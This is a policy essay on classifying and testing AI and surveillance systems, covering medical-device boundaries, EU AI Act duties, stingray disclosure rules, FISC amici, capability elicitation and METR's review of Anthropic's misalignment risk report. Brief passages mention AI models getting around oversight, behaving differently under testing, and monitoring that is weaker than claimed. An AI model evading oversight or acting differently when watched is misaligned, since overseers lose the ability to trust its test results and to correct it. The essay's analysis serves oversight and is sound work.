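Regulators of medical devices have long classified products by intended purpose, and language models are making that harder. On 5 February 2026, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on the problem as part of AI Airlock, its programme for working through regulatory questions with companies. Participants included people from industry, the health service, universities and patient groups. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports their views and states that it is "not an MHRA policy position".

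TORTUS, one of two companies that brought real products to the workshop, makes a tool that transcribes a consultation, picks out the clinically relevant information and turns it into notes and letters. The company has declared it a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class. Participants considered when such a tool stops documenting what a doctor said and starts supporting a diagnosis, which would probably move it to a higher class.

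Numan, an online healthcare provider, brought Nu, a health coach that runs on a language model. Numan presents Nu as a wellness tool, not a medical device. The company planned to have Nu explain customers' blood-test results, and the question was whether this would make Nu a medical device. Participants thought Nu would come close to being one once it began to interpret an individual's medical data, or claimed to manage, diagnose or treat a condition.

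Both companies took part openly and put their boundary questions to the regulator, so these are examples of honest uncertainty about a category.

The participants listed words that tend to signal a medical purpose when they appear in a statement of purpose. These included verbs such as "diagnose", "screen", "prescribe", "assess" and "alleviate", and nouns such as "disease", "disorder" and "syndrome". Outputs about changes in dosage or treatment, or about the risk of a condition, also suggested a medical purpose. But participants did not think single words were enough. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but they felt it might be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication.

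A word list can help a reviewer notice a claim, but applicants can also use it to learn which words to avoid. A company could replace "screens for disease" with "offers insights into your wellbeing" without changing the software.

Participants saw similar limits in disclaimers. They felt that a line such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" should not keep a model out of regulation if the model tells users something new and definite about their health. They suggested that qualification should ultimately depend on what the product does and the risks it poses. This would go further than British law as the MHRA describes it, under which the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material determine whether a product has a medical purpose.

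Language models strengthen the case for this change because, as the MHRA notes, the manufacturer's intention does not always determine what a model produces. Unlike a glucose meter, a health coach built on a language model might give advice about depression if a user asks.

Still, judging by function leaves difficult lines to draw. Participants thought that "You have this disease" was medical advice but "You may have this disease" was not, because it left the decision to the user. This distinction looks fragile, since a worried patient may act on either sentence, a company could avoid giving "medical advice" by adding the word "may", and a language model may use both phrasings on the same day.

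Workshop participants also questioned relying on a human check. Doctors may find a note-taking tool so accurate that they stop reading its notes carefully. If a company has classified the tool as low-risk because a doctor reviews everything, doctors may then rely on it more than that classification allows for, even though the software and its stated purpose have not changed.

### Whether a capability test would catch every general-purpose model

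If regulators classified systems by capability alone, almost everything built on a large language model would be high-risk, because the same model can rank CVs, assess a loan application and recommend a political party. A cooking assistant built on that model would fall into the same category as a recruitment system, and regulators could no longer use the category to decide which systems to scrutinise. This is the main objection to a capability test, and it succeeds against a test based on capability alone.

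That argument is less convincing if the regulator classifies the whole system instead of the model inside it. The company that sells the cooking assistant also decides what data it can reach, which actions it can take and which requests it will answer. If the assistant can only retrieve recipes, it cannot rank job applicants, even if the underlying model could do so elsewhere. Participants in the British workshop suggested similar measures, such as restricting a tool to predefined uses or disabling diagnostic outputs in products not meant for clinical use. The European Commission accepts the same idea in its section on elections, where a general-purpose chatbot stays out of the high-risk category if it has sufficient safeguards, such as clearly refusing to give voting advice.

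EU law now contains a rule like this, though it defines a ban rather than the high-risk category. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the European Parliament and Council's text, a provider may not put a system on the market if producing such material is its intended purpose. The provider also may not do so if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and its design or capabilities make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.

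This rule uses all three tests. It does not ban every image generator that could produce the material, and the regulation's preamble says that providers may still develop the technical capability. But the provider has to plan for foreseeable attempts to get round its safeguards and must correct reported misuse. The safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Because the rule is new, it is not yet clear how strictly authorities will apply it.

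Filtering may not transfer easily to the high-risk category. A filter can often recognise a sexual image, but ranking people is harder to detect, because a manager can paste in five career summaries and ask who seems most reliable without mentioning a job. In such cases, limits on access and functions will probably work better than text filters.

A limit also counts only if the people it restrains cannot easily remove it. Leaving a function out of the software is a strong limit. A lock that only the vendor can open is weaker but may be adequate. A setting that the customer's administrator can change does not reduce the system's capability. The Justice Department also set a technical limit when it required agents to configure cell-site simulators as pen registers, but uninformed judges could not check it.

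Technical limits also put a product at a commercial disadvantage. Participants in the British workshop worried that patients would abandon a restricted health tool for a general chatbot that answers anything. They strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. This would protect the regulated products but also take away information that many people find useful.

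The objection still largely holds for products sold on their ability to do almost anything, because the companies offering them will not want to narrow them. But classifying by stated purpose does not avoid the problem, at least as the Commission reads the Act. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the draft, concludes that general-purpose systems can be high-risk when their providers do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The provider of an unrestricted assistant could therefore face the strict rules under either test.

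The Act partly addresses this by moving duties to whoever gives a general system a high-risk purpose. If a recruitment firm turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking applicants, the firm takes on the provider's obligations. Since the July amendments, the original provider must help by supplying documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A written exclusion may therefore excuse the original provider from helping the firm even if it does not keep the system out of the high-risk category.

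A system's capabilities are probably more useful for deciding what a reviewer should ask about than for setting every duty that follows. A regulator could require an explanation for each sensitive function, then apply the stricter rules only where the function is available in practice and someone is reasonably likely to use it.

### The city camera example under each test

The hypothetical city's board has to choose between its category for plate readers and its stricter category for tools that identify or follow people. The software arrives with two functions switched off, searching by description and linking sightings.

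| Test | What the board considers | Resulting category | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Finding stolen cars and vehicles linked to serious crimes | Plate readers | A sales page that advertises searches for people |
| Foreseeable use | How police elsewhere use the same functions, and how easily an administrator can turn them on | Tools that identify or follow people | A reliable lock that the department cannot open |
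| Capability | Everything the installed software can do, including functions that are off | Tools that identify or follow people | A version without the two functions |

The first result depends on whose purpose the board considers. The police department wrote the application, but under the EU AI Act the purpose that counts is that of the provider, here the vendor. If the vendor advertises searches for people and the board reads its materials in the way the Commission proposes, a purpose test also puts the system in the stricter category. The tests give different results mainly when the board reads only the application.

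Under the AI Act itself, however, the software might not be high-risk even if the applicant described it fully. The European Commission says that searches based on number plates or specific clothes are not remote biometric identification because they do not use biometric data. The draft takes the same view of police software that tracks a fleeing suspect across cameras by clothing colour and body outline. This would change if the software compared faces with a database of known people.

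It is less certain how to classify the function that joins sightings. Annex III separately lists systems intended for profiling people in criminal investigations, and profiling can include analysing someone's movements. Software that predicted where a person would go next would probably qualify, but software that only listed times and places might not, because the list would contain no prediction or judgement about the person.

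In that case the system would get lighter treatment because of how legislators defined the category, not because the applicant concealed anything. The city's board is better placed because its stricter category covers tools that follow people by any method. If the board used the EU's biometric definition instead, the department could disclose everything and still use the software to follow a man in a red scarf across the city under the plate-reader rules.

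## What an application should have to disclose

An oversight body needs an account of what a system can do, whichever test it uses to classify the system. The federal pen-register law does not require applicants to provide one, and judges in Tacoma and Baltimore signed orders without knowing that police planned to use a cell-site simulator. Once that became public, judges, legislators and the Justice Department began to set out what officers must tell a court about the device. New AI laws also require disclosure, but some of these requirements cover only a system's intended use, and some depend on how the developer has classified its own system.

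### What officers must tell a judge about a simulator

The 22 judges of the Superior Court in Pierce County, which includes Tacoma, acted first, without waiting for a new statute. *Judges impose rare, stricter requirement for “stingray” use by police* (Farivar, 2014) reported in November 2014 that they had begun requiring officers to ask for specific permission to use a simulator. Officers had to explain when and how they planned to use it, and swear that they would not store data from people who were not targets, according to SC Media. Privacy SOS's *Transparency around stingray use in Tacoma leads to accountability*, an article from the ACLU of Massachusetts, credits journalists with the change and notes that police had at first fought requests for the records. The judges could presumably have asked for the same information years earlier if they had known about the simulators.

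Washington's legislature required disclosure statewide in May 2015, but put most of the detail in the judge's order instead of the officer's application. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Pen registers, trap and trace devices, cell site simulator devices*, the application needs little more than the names of the officer and agency and a certification that the information is relevant. The order must list every category of data the cell site simulator will collect from the target's phone, the area it will cover, whether it will collect data from other phones and of what kind, and any disruption it may cause to the network. A judge cannot complete that list without learning that a simulator will be used and roughly what it does. But if the officer drafts the order for the judge to sign, the list may become standard wording that nobody reads closely.

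The Washington law, as enacted, requires disclosure of what the simulator will collect under a particular order, which may be less than it could collect. Privacy SOS reported that Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, praised the bill for requiring full disclosure of the device's capabilities, but the enacted text does not quite go that far.

The Department of Justice followed in September 2015 with a policy that required its own agents to get a warrant in most cases. Applications must give enough information "to ensure that the courts are aware that the technology may be used". They should describe the technique in general terms, state that other phones nearby will also send their identifiers and may briefly lose service, and explain how agents will delete the data collected from those phones. The department also offered sample applications with more technical detail for courts that want it, and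 told agents to consult its computer-crime lawyers before departing from the samples.

Samples help only if their contents are adequate, and the agents whom Judge Owsley turned down in 2012 had also used a form that the department had approved. The policy also has less force than a statute. It states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, and The Washington Times (2015) noted that it did not apply to state and local police. It does apply when federal agents use a simulator to help a local force.

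Illinois went furthest. The General Assembly's *Citizen Privacy Protection Act* requires an application to describe "the nature and capabilities of the cell site simulator device", how police will deploy it, whether it will obtain data from other people's phones, and how police will protect those people's privacy. If police break these rules, the court presumes that the resulting evidence is inadmissible unless the state proves a recognised exception. The law took effect on 1 January 2017, according to the General Assembly's *Prohibited use of cell site simulator devices*.

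| Rule | Naming and explaining the device | Effects on bystanders | Deletion of bystanders' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce County judges, 2014 | Officers say that they plan to use a simulator, when and how | Covered only by the promise about storage | Officers swear not to store it |
| Washington statute, 2015 | The order authorises a simulator and lists the data it will collect and the area it will cover | The order states what data it will collect from other phones and any network disruption | The statute requires immediate deletion, so the application need not describe it |
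| Justice Department policy, 2015 | The application makes the court aware of the simulator and describes the technique in general terms | The application says that other phones will respond and may lose service | The application says how agents will handle it |
| Illinois statute, 2017 | The application describes the device's nature, capabilities and deployment | The application says whether police will obtain data from other phones | The application describes the procedure, within limits of 24 or 72 hours |

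Whether an application must describe uses or capabilities matters most for functions that police do not plan to use. Suppose a simulator has interception software that is switched off. A Washington order would not mention the software, because the police will not collect any content with it. The federal policy bars agents from collecting content, so an application that describes the planned technique could leave the software out too. Illinois law allows police to use a simulator only to locate or identify a phone, but an Illinois application should still mention the software because it is one of the device's capabilities. The judge can then order the police to keep it off.

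The two state laws also closed an older gap by defining a simulator to include a "digital analyzer" that only listens for signals. Judge Edwards had concluded in 1995 that federal agents needed no order to use a device of that kind.

A model bill from the ACLU would require officers to describe the simulator's nature and capabilities. It would also require them, as none of these rules does, to show that methods with less effect on bystanders would not work. The Baltimore police could perhaps have met this requirement, since the phone company's location data proved too imprecise to find their suspect.

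### What city ordinances ask for

City surveillance ordinances require a public report or policy on a whole programme, often before the police buy or use the technology. This approach should suit AI systems well, because a description of one search would reveal little about software that will handle thousands of them.

Applicants may leave out information even when the rules ask for it. Berkeley's police left the vendor's data rights out of a report despite the city's ordinance, and the review board saw the contract only at the last minute. An ordinance would work better if it required the department to attach the contract and deliver everything several weeks before the vote.

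A reviewer who reads only a policy cannot tell what is missing from it. In New York, it took an audit to show that the police drone policy left out some of what the drones could do.

### Documentation and registration under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires the most from providers of high-risk systems, who must prepare technical documentation that shows how the system meets the Act's requirements and gives authorities the information to check. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, supply this documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission is to design and outside assessors must accept. This should save start-ups some money, but a company's size is a poor guide to what its product can do, since a firm of ten people can build on a leading model.

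Providers that claim the exemption for limited tasks, such as preparatory work, face fewer requirements. They must write down their reasons before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see them. They must also enter the system in an EU database. *Annex II*, published by Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, reproduces the original list of what providers had to enter: the product's trade name, its intended purpose, the condition they relied on, a short summary of their grounds and the countries where they offered it.

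The 2026 amendments kept the duty to register but removed the summary of grounds and the list of countries. A journalist or a rival company will be able to see that a vendor has classed its product as a preparatory tool, but not why. A national authority can get the reasons, but only by picking that product out of the database and asking. In the preamble, the legislators call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but their claim that a simpler entry does not undermine the Act's protection is doubtful in this respect.

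Neither version of the entry has to state what the system can do. The provider describes the intended purpose, so the register can understate a system in the same way an application can. A provider that decides its system falls entirely outside the listed uses needs no exemption and so has nothing to register. The vendor in the city camera example might decide this about its description search, since the Commission's draft guidelines say that searching by clothing does not use biometric data.

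The EU asks about capability more directly when a company sells a general-purpose model that poses "systemic" risks. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must give regulators a detailed report with evaluation results and a description of the model's capabilities. If a company uses such a model only internally, regulators mainly receive a high-level account of its safety procedures.

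### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Both laws regulate developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Kwon and Casper, writing in January 2026, describe the two laws' disclosure duties as nearly identical. A developer must publish a transparency report before it makes a new frontier model available to others. Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. Every quarter, they must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

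These duties do not depend on a model's intended purpose, so a developer cannot avoid them by calling its model an office assistant. Officials may still not learn what the model can do, because they receive a summary of the quarterly assessment without the underlying test data, and neither law gives them an independent way to check it. Developers must review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.

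Each developer also sets its own criteria for when it has changed a model enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March the system may be considerably more capable, but if the company counted each adjustment as minor, it would not have had to disclose anything before the next quarterly summary.

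Neither law would do much to help a city board reviewing camera software. The developer of the underlying model might have reported on catastrophic risks, but not on what a camera vendor later built with the model.

### When a regulator needs information to get information

A regulator can usually demand documents only from companies within its jurisdiction. Kwon and Casper point out a circular problem with systems a company uses only internally. To establish jurisdiction, the regulator may need to know how much computing power went into training the system, what it can do and how staff use it. But the regulator cannot demand those facts until it has established jurisdiction.

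The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This is far deeper access than California or New York law provides, but the department would first have to know which companies to ask. The bill's ban on deployment without compliance applies only when a developer releases a system outside the company. A developer could therefore use a powerful system internally for years without the department finding out, unless an employee came forward.

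A reviewer faces a similar problem when an application understates what a system can do. The board in the city camera example can require audits and evidence of accuracy only for tools that identify or follow people, but it may need to see that kind of evidence before it realises that the software is such a tool. The board is better placed than a regulator looking for an internal system, because the vendor sells its software openly and board members can read the sales material.

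One option is to require developers to register. New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. Officials then at least know whom to ask. California has no such register, so its regulators have to identify the developers themselves. But Kwon and Casper note that New York's register covers developers, so it does not show which systems they run internally or how capable those systems are. The EU database lists individual systems, including exempt ones, which gives an authority more specific information to start from.

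An oversight body's power to ask questions could also depend on a fact that is hard to disguise. The EU's AI Office, for example, supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model, so it does not first have to prove that a system is dangerous. Under the 2026 amendments, it can impose daily penalty payments until a company answers a formal request for information. Kwon and Casper also suggest a threshold based on the total computing power a company has used to run a system. This would be easier to verify than a description of the system's work, but could cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

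Employees can also tell regulators what a register does not show. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of serious safety incidents and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel for reporting concerns internally. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. Such rules work only if an employee recognises that something is wrong and is willing to risk their career by reporting it.

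A city can deal with much of the problem more simply by asking on every purchase request whether any of the equipment or software records images, sound or people's movements. San Diego's Environmental Services Department would have had to answer yes in 2016, even though its staff thought they were buying streetlights. That answer could have led to a fuller set of questions before anyone decided whether the purchase counted as surveillance.

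### A disclosure form for the city camera example

The board in the invented city received an application for "updated licence-plate reader software" that didn't mention two of the software's functions. A form with six questions would make such functions much harder to leave out.

| Question on the form | What a complete answer would include |
|---|---|
| What can the installed software do? List every function, whether or not you plan to use it. | Plate search, search for people by written description, and joining sightings from different cameras |
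| Which functions are off, and who can turn them on? | The last two, which the department's own administrator can turn on |
| What are the strongest test results for each function? | The vendor's best results, with the number of cameras and the settings used |
| What changes do you expect before the next review? | Planned updates, and whether the vendor can make others without the city's consent |
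| Does any agreement limit what you may tell this board? | Yes or no, with a copy of the agreement |
| What is the nearest stricter category, and why does it not apply? | "Tools that identify or follow people", with the department's reasons |

The department may not know the answers to the first four questions, so the vendor should answer them in a separate signed statement. "We do not know" should be an acceptable answer, because the board then learns what still needs testing. The AI Act comparably requires providers of high-risk systems and the companies that supply their models or components to agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will give, although some free and open-source suppliers are exempt.

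The third question asks for the strongest results because an average can hide what the software does when skilled people use it. The board will also want to know how often a description search picks out the wrong person, but that concerns reliability, and the board's stricter category already requires evidence of accuracy.

If applicants had to disclose secrecy agreements like the one that restricted Baltimore's police, the board would at least know when it was getting a restricted account. Disclosure would not release the applicant from the agreement, but the board could refuse to decide until the other party lifted the restriction. The board should see the agreement itself because a summary may leave out the important part. Tacoma blacked out most of its agreement when a campaign group asked for it, and a judge later ruled that this broke the state's public-records law. The city had to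 pay $50,000 and legal fees (Ruud, 2017, *Tacoma hit with $50,000 fine plus legal fees over Stingray nondisclosure agreement*).

The last question is probably the most valuable. Reviewers normally have to think of the stricter category themselves, and the judge in the Baltimore case had little reason to. With this form, the applicant has to name the category and argue that it doesn't apply. The AI Act requires similar reasoning from providers that claim the exemption, but they can keep it in their files until an authority asks. The invented department could truthfully write that it intends to look for cars, but would find it much harder to explain why software that can find a man by his red scarf is not a tool for identifying or following people.

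A dishonest applicant could still leave description search off a form that asks for "every function", but the list would then be false, and a tester could discover that by trying the software. Leaving it out of a general product summary may break no rule. The form could also help when everyone is honest. A question about queries might not have brought up the FBI's participants filter, but a request for a list of functions might have, because the reviewer would then decide what counted as a query.

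### Trade secrets, security and volume

Developers have good reasons to worry about disclosure. Kwon and Casper accept that AI models and the methods for building and evaluating them can be legitimate trade secrets, and that information given to a regulator may be exposed by a security breach or a public-records request. They suggest that developers report confidentially and include more of the underlying test data than SB 53 requires, and they cite banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals as industries with similar arrangements. Regulators would need secure facilities and technically skilled staff to handle the material.

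To classify camera software, a city's oversight board needs a list of the software's functions and some test results, but not source code or model weights. A vendor could not plausibly call a function secret if it had advertised that function to police departments.

Security is a better reason for withholding some details. If the form listed the exact conditions under which description search fails, people could use them to avoid the cameras. Courts deal with this by sealing documents. In Washington, a simulator order stays sealed until the court decides otherwise. Illinois normally allows sealing for up to 180 days, with extensions if the investigation is still active or the circumstances are exceptional. A board that meets in public could put sensitive test results in a confidential annex and keep the list of functions public.

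Length may be the hardest problem to control, because every new disclosure duty adds pages, and an applicant can comply with every duty while burying the most important information. Judges who spend only a few minutes on a warrant application will not learn much from a forty-page technical appendix. The answers should therefore fit on a page or two at the front, starting with whatever has changed since the last approval, with contracts and test reports attached for anyone who wants to check. In San Diego, a line on the first page about the cameras in the new units would have helped the council more than the cost table near the end of the packet.

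## Testing what the applicant says

A completed disclosure form is still the applicant's own account of the system. An oversight body can check that account by having somebody argue against the applicant, asking an independent expert what the description means, or having a tester try the system. A lawyer may spot a doubtful label, and an engineer may recognise the equipment behind vague wording, but usually only a test will show whether the installed product matches its description.

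### Outside lawyers at the FISC

The FISC heard only from the government when it approved the bulk collection of internet metadata in 2004 and phone records in 2006. After Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about such programmes, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which gave the court a standing list of amici. The presiding judges of the FISC and its appeals court name at least five people to the list. These people may be experts in privacy, intelligence collection or communications technology, and must be eligible for a security clearance. Most of those who have served are lawyers.

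An amicus may read the application, earlier rulings and anything else the court considers relevant. The law gives amici no power to inspect an agency's software or question its engineers, so they work mainly from what the government has told the judge.

Under the 2015 law, a judge had to appoint an amicus only when an application raised a novel or significant question of law, and even then could decline by finding the appointment inappropriate. Most applications concern a single target and raise no such question, so amici have appeared in only a small share of the court's cases. This trigger works badly against understatement. An application that describes a new tool as a familiar one looks routine, so the judge has to suspect a problem already to appoint an amicus who could look for one.

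Amici had mixed results in the early reviews of Section 702. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, a former federal prosecutor, argued that the FBI should not be free to search the data for evidence of crimes unrelated to national security. Judge Thomas Hogan disagreed and approved the procedures, but he ordered the government to report each time FBI staff read an American's information after a search not meant to find foreign intelligence.

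The amici had more success in 2018. Congress had just required a record of every search term associated with an American, and the FBI proposed to log all its searches without marking which ones concerned Americans. The amici argued that this broke the new law, and Judge Boasberg agreed. He also found the FBI's safeguards too weak and favoured the amici's suggestion that agents write down their reasons before reading the results of a search about an American. The government lost its appeal in 2019 and changed the rules.

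In April 2024, Congress required the court to appoint amici to review the yearly Section 702 certifications, according to *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*, a government summary of the law. For these reviews, an appointment no longer depends on the judge noticing a problem first. The statute still lets the judge do without an amicus if an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay.

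Amici were probably at their most useful in the 2018 case, because the procedures set out the FBI's plan for keeping records and a careful lawyer could compare it with the statute. It is much harder to challenge a tool or a legal interpretation that the papers do not mention. In the March 2025 case, the two amici could address the government's broad reading of the drug provision only after a separate application had revealed it.

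Outsiders do sometimes get a fact disclosed. Their brief in the Milwaukee case led the government to admit using a cell-site simulator, but only after Damian Patrick had been convicted.

A city board could use the same idea by paying a lawyer, before it votes, to argue that an application belongs in the stricter category. In the city camera example, that lawyer would have a reason to read the vendor's sales page, which the board members may not have read. This approach suits a purchase that can wait a month better than an urgent warrant, because a judge cannot easily find a lawyer with security clearance to argue the other side while police are looking for a murder suspect.

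### Britain's Technology Advisory Panel

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees surveillance by the police and intelligence agencies. Judicial Commissioners, who are current or former senior judges, review the more intrusive warrants before they take effect. In the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Parliament provided for a Technology Advisory Panel to give the Commissioners technical advice. The panel's purpose is to advise on the impact of changing technology and on ways to use surveillance powers while minimising interference with privacy (Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), *Technology Advisory Panel*). In January 2026, the Commissioner reappointed its chair, the University of Glasgow computer scientist Muffy Calder, for another two years (IPCO, 2026).

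The panel only advises the judges, and its advice cannot constrain a Judicial Commissioner's decision. That seems right for questions of law and proportionality, but it also means a judge can misunderstand good advice or never ask for any.

IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes the panel's work in more detail. That year the panel gave briefings on subjects including end-to-end encryption, drones, machine learning and internet connection records. Inspectors and Judicial Commissioners brought it questions as they arose, and it answered some of them informally. Panel members also joined inspections and helped the Commissioner investigate a serious compliance failure with significant national security implications.

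The informal questions may be the most valuable part. An engineer who had seen a cell-site simulator could have told Judge Williams in a five-minute call what the Baltimore police might mean by "initiate a signal". Magistrate Judge Owsley could ask only the agent and the prosecutor.

Advisers who join inspections can also see the screens that staff use, whereas those who only read applications learn what agencies write about their tools. If an adviser had watched an FBI agent click on a participant's name, they might have asked what the software did next. But the published account of the panel's 2019 work does not show how often the advice changed a decision, and outsiders have little evidence for judging the panel's influence. According to IPCO, much of the advice is too sensitive to publish, and the Commissioner decides what to release.

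General knowledge of a technology also can't establish what a particular system does, so somebody has to examine the system itself. A panel could have told a judge that some simulators can intercept calls, but not whether the one in a particular police van had the software installed. Commercial AI products make this harder because two customers can buy the same product with different functions switched on, and the vendor may change either customer's functions a month later.

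### Hands-on testing and elicitation

Many claims in an application are easy to test. The board in the city camera example could give a technician an administrator's account on the version the police plan to install. The technician would turn on every function, type "man in a red scarf" and see what came back. If matching images appeared, the board would know that the software can search for people, whatever the applicant called it.

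A failed search is harder to interpret, because the software may lack the function or the technician may have used the wrong phrase, searched too few cameras or missed a setting. Testers of AI models face this problem on a larger scale. They deal with it through elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. They reword the request, break the task into steps, and give the model worked examples or tools such as a web browser. They may also let it use more computing power, take the best of many attempts, or train it further on similar tasks.

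Test results give a lower bound on a system's capability, because each success establishes something the system can do. If all the attempts fail, the lower bound does not rise, because the failures show only that these testers could not get the system to do the task with the methods and time they had. A police department that uses the software every day for three years may find a method that a technician missed in an afternoon of testing.

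Testing by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, shows how hard it is to put an upper bound on a model's abilities. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get an upper bound quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. It also misread some nuanced instructions and made poor choices on a more open-ended research task. METR could not set an upper bound with these tasks and said it would need to develop more hard ones.

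METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend across earlier models and on a little extra information from Anthropic. This approach is reasonable, but it relies on the new model roughly following that trend and on Anthropic's information being accurate.

### How many trials are enough

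Some capabilities appear only occasionally, because AI systems can give different answers to the same request. Suppose the camera vendor says that its software refuses to search for people by religion, but 2% of such searches get through. A tester who tries once has a 98% chance of seeing a refusal. If the trials are independent, a tester who tries 50 times still has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing only refusals, and would then report that the block worked every time.

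If a system fails in 2% of trials, the tester needs at least 149 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, because 149 is the smallest n for which 0.98ⁿ is no more than 0.05. The number rises quickly for rarer failures.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that 50 trials miss it | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
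| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

By the same arithmetic, if a tester sees no failures in 50 trials, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%, since a rate that high would produce 50 clean trials about one time in twenty. In a report to the board, "no failures in 50 searches, so the rate is probably below 6%" is much more useful than "the block works".

At a 2% success rate, a department that made 1,000 such attempts a year would succeed about 20 times. An officer who badly wanted a result could also keep trying, and 50 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success.

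These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running more trials reduces error due to chance, but it doesn't correct for tests that differ from real use. If a tester enters one phrase 149 times and the software always treats it the same way, the tester has learned only how the software treats that phrase. Officers might word the search differently, misspell it or write it in Spanish. Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them than they do in ordinary use.

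### Which rules a test can enforce

Testing also costs money, and a regulator would prefer that companies with unsuitable systems did not apply. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, work out when a regulator can arrange this. In their model, the provider knows more about its system than the regulator, who sees only the system's results on a limited set of tests.

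The provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the provider can earn, depending on how the system does in the tests. The regulator wants a menu that keeps out every provider that breaks the rule, because it would expect to lose money by entering, while offering every compliant provider at least one licence on which it can expect to make a profit.

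Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists if and only if the set of failing systems is closed and convex, where each system is described by the pattern of results it would produce over unlimited testing. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two patterns that fail the rule also fails it. "Closed" means roughly that the set includes its boundary, so a pattern must also fail if failing patterns can get as close to it as you like.

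Suppose the city's board requires description search to find the right person more than 65% of the time both by day and by night. Neither of the vendor's two models meets this requirement.

| | Correct by day | Correct by night | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | No |
| Model B | 50% | 90% | No |
| Random choice between A and B for each search | 70% | 70% | Yes |

The vendor can pass without improving either model by having the software toss a coin before each search to choose between them. Under any licence, this mixture's expected earnings are the average of what model A and model B would earn, so if neither model can earn back the fee, the mixture can't either. Whatever menu of licences the regulator offers, it has to let in a failing model or shut out a mixture that passes.

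The problem does not arise if the board sets a single threshold for average accuracy, because mixing two systems that score 65% or less cannot produce a score above 65%. When the failing patterns form a closed, convex set, the regulator can draw a straight line separating them from any given compliant system and turn that line into a licence. The proof covers the general case, in which the line becomes a flat surface in many dimensions.

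The result is awkward for regulators because they tend to use checklists. A system that must meet five criteria fails if it misses any one, so the set of failing systems is a union of five sets and is usually no longer convex. A regulator can respond by treating every mixture of failing systems as a failure, which keeps out the bad providers but also some good ones.

The theorem is about incentives, and it assumes that providers know how their systems perform and care about expected profit. City boards do not normally tie a vendor's earnings to test results, though a contract with penalties would come close. The model also assumes that the regulator cannot look inside the system. A board may be able to ask whether the software switches between models and then test each one separately, an option the theorem leaves out.

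The model has a more basic limit when applicants understate what a system can do. Its only evidence is test results, and a function that is switched off during the tests produces none, so even a rule with the right mathematical form would miss it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies now let outside evaluators check some of their claims about risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, gives METR's view of one such claim. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

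The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of their training or the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The reassuring conclusion therefore depends heavily on what the models can do, and testing can establish only a minimum for that.

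This review checked Anthropic's reasoning and did not test the models. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report, so they could not have noticed a problem that the report left out. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Even so, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

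Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. An evaluator may still write more cautiously when the company has these powers, and readers cannot tell whether it has done so.

METR had much more access for its next project, which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that from 12 August to 29 October, METR received internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given them.

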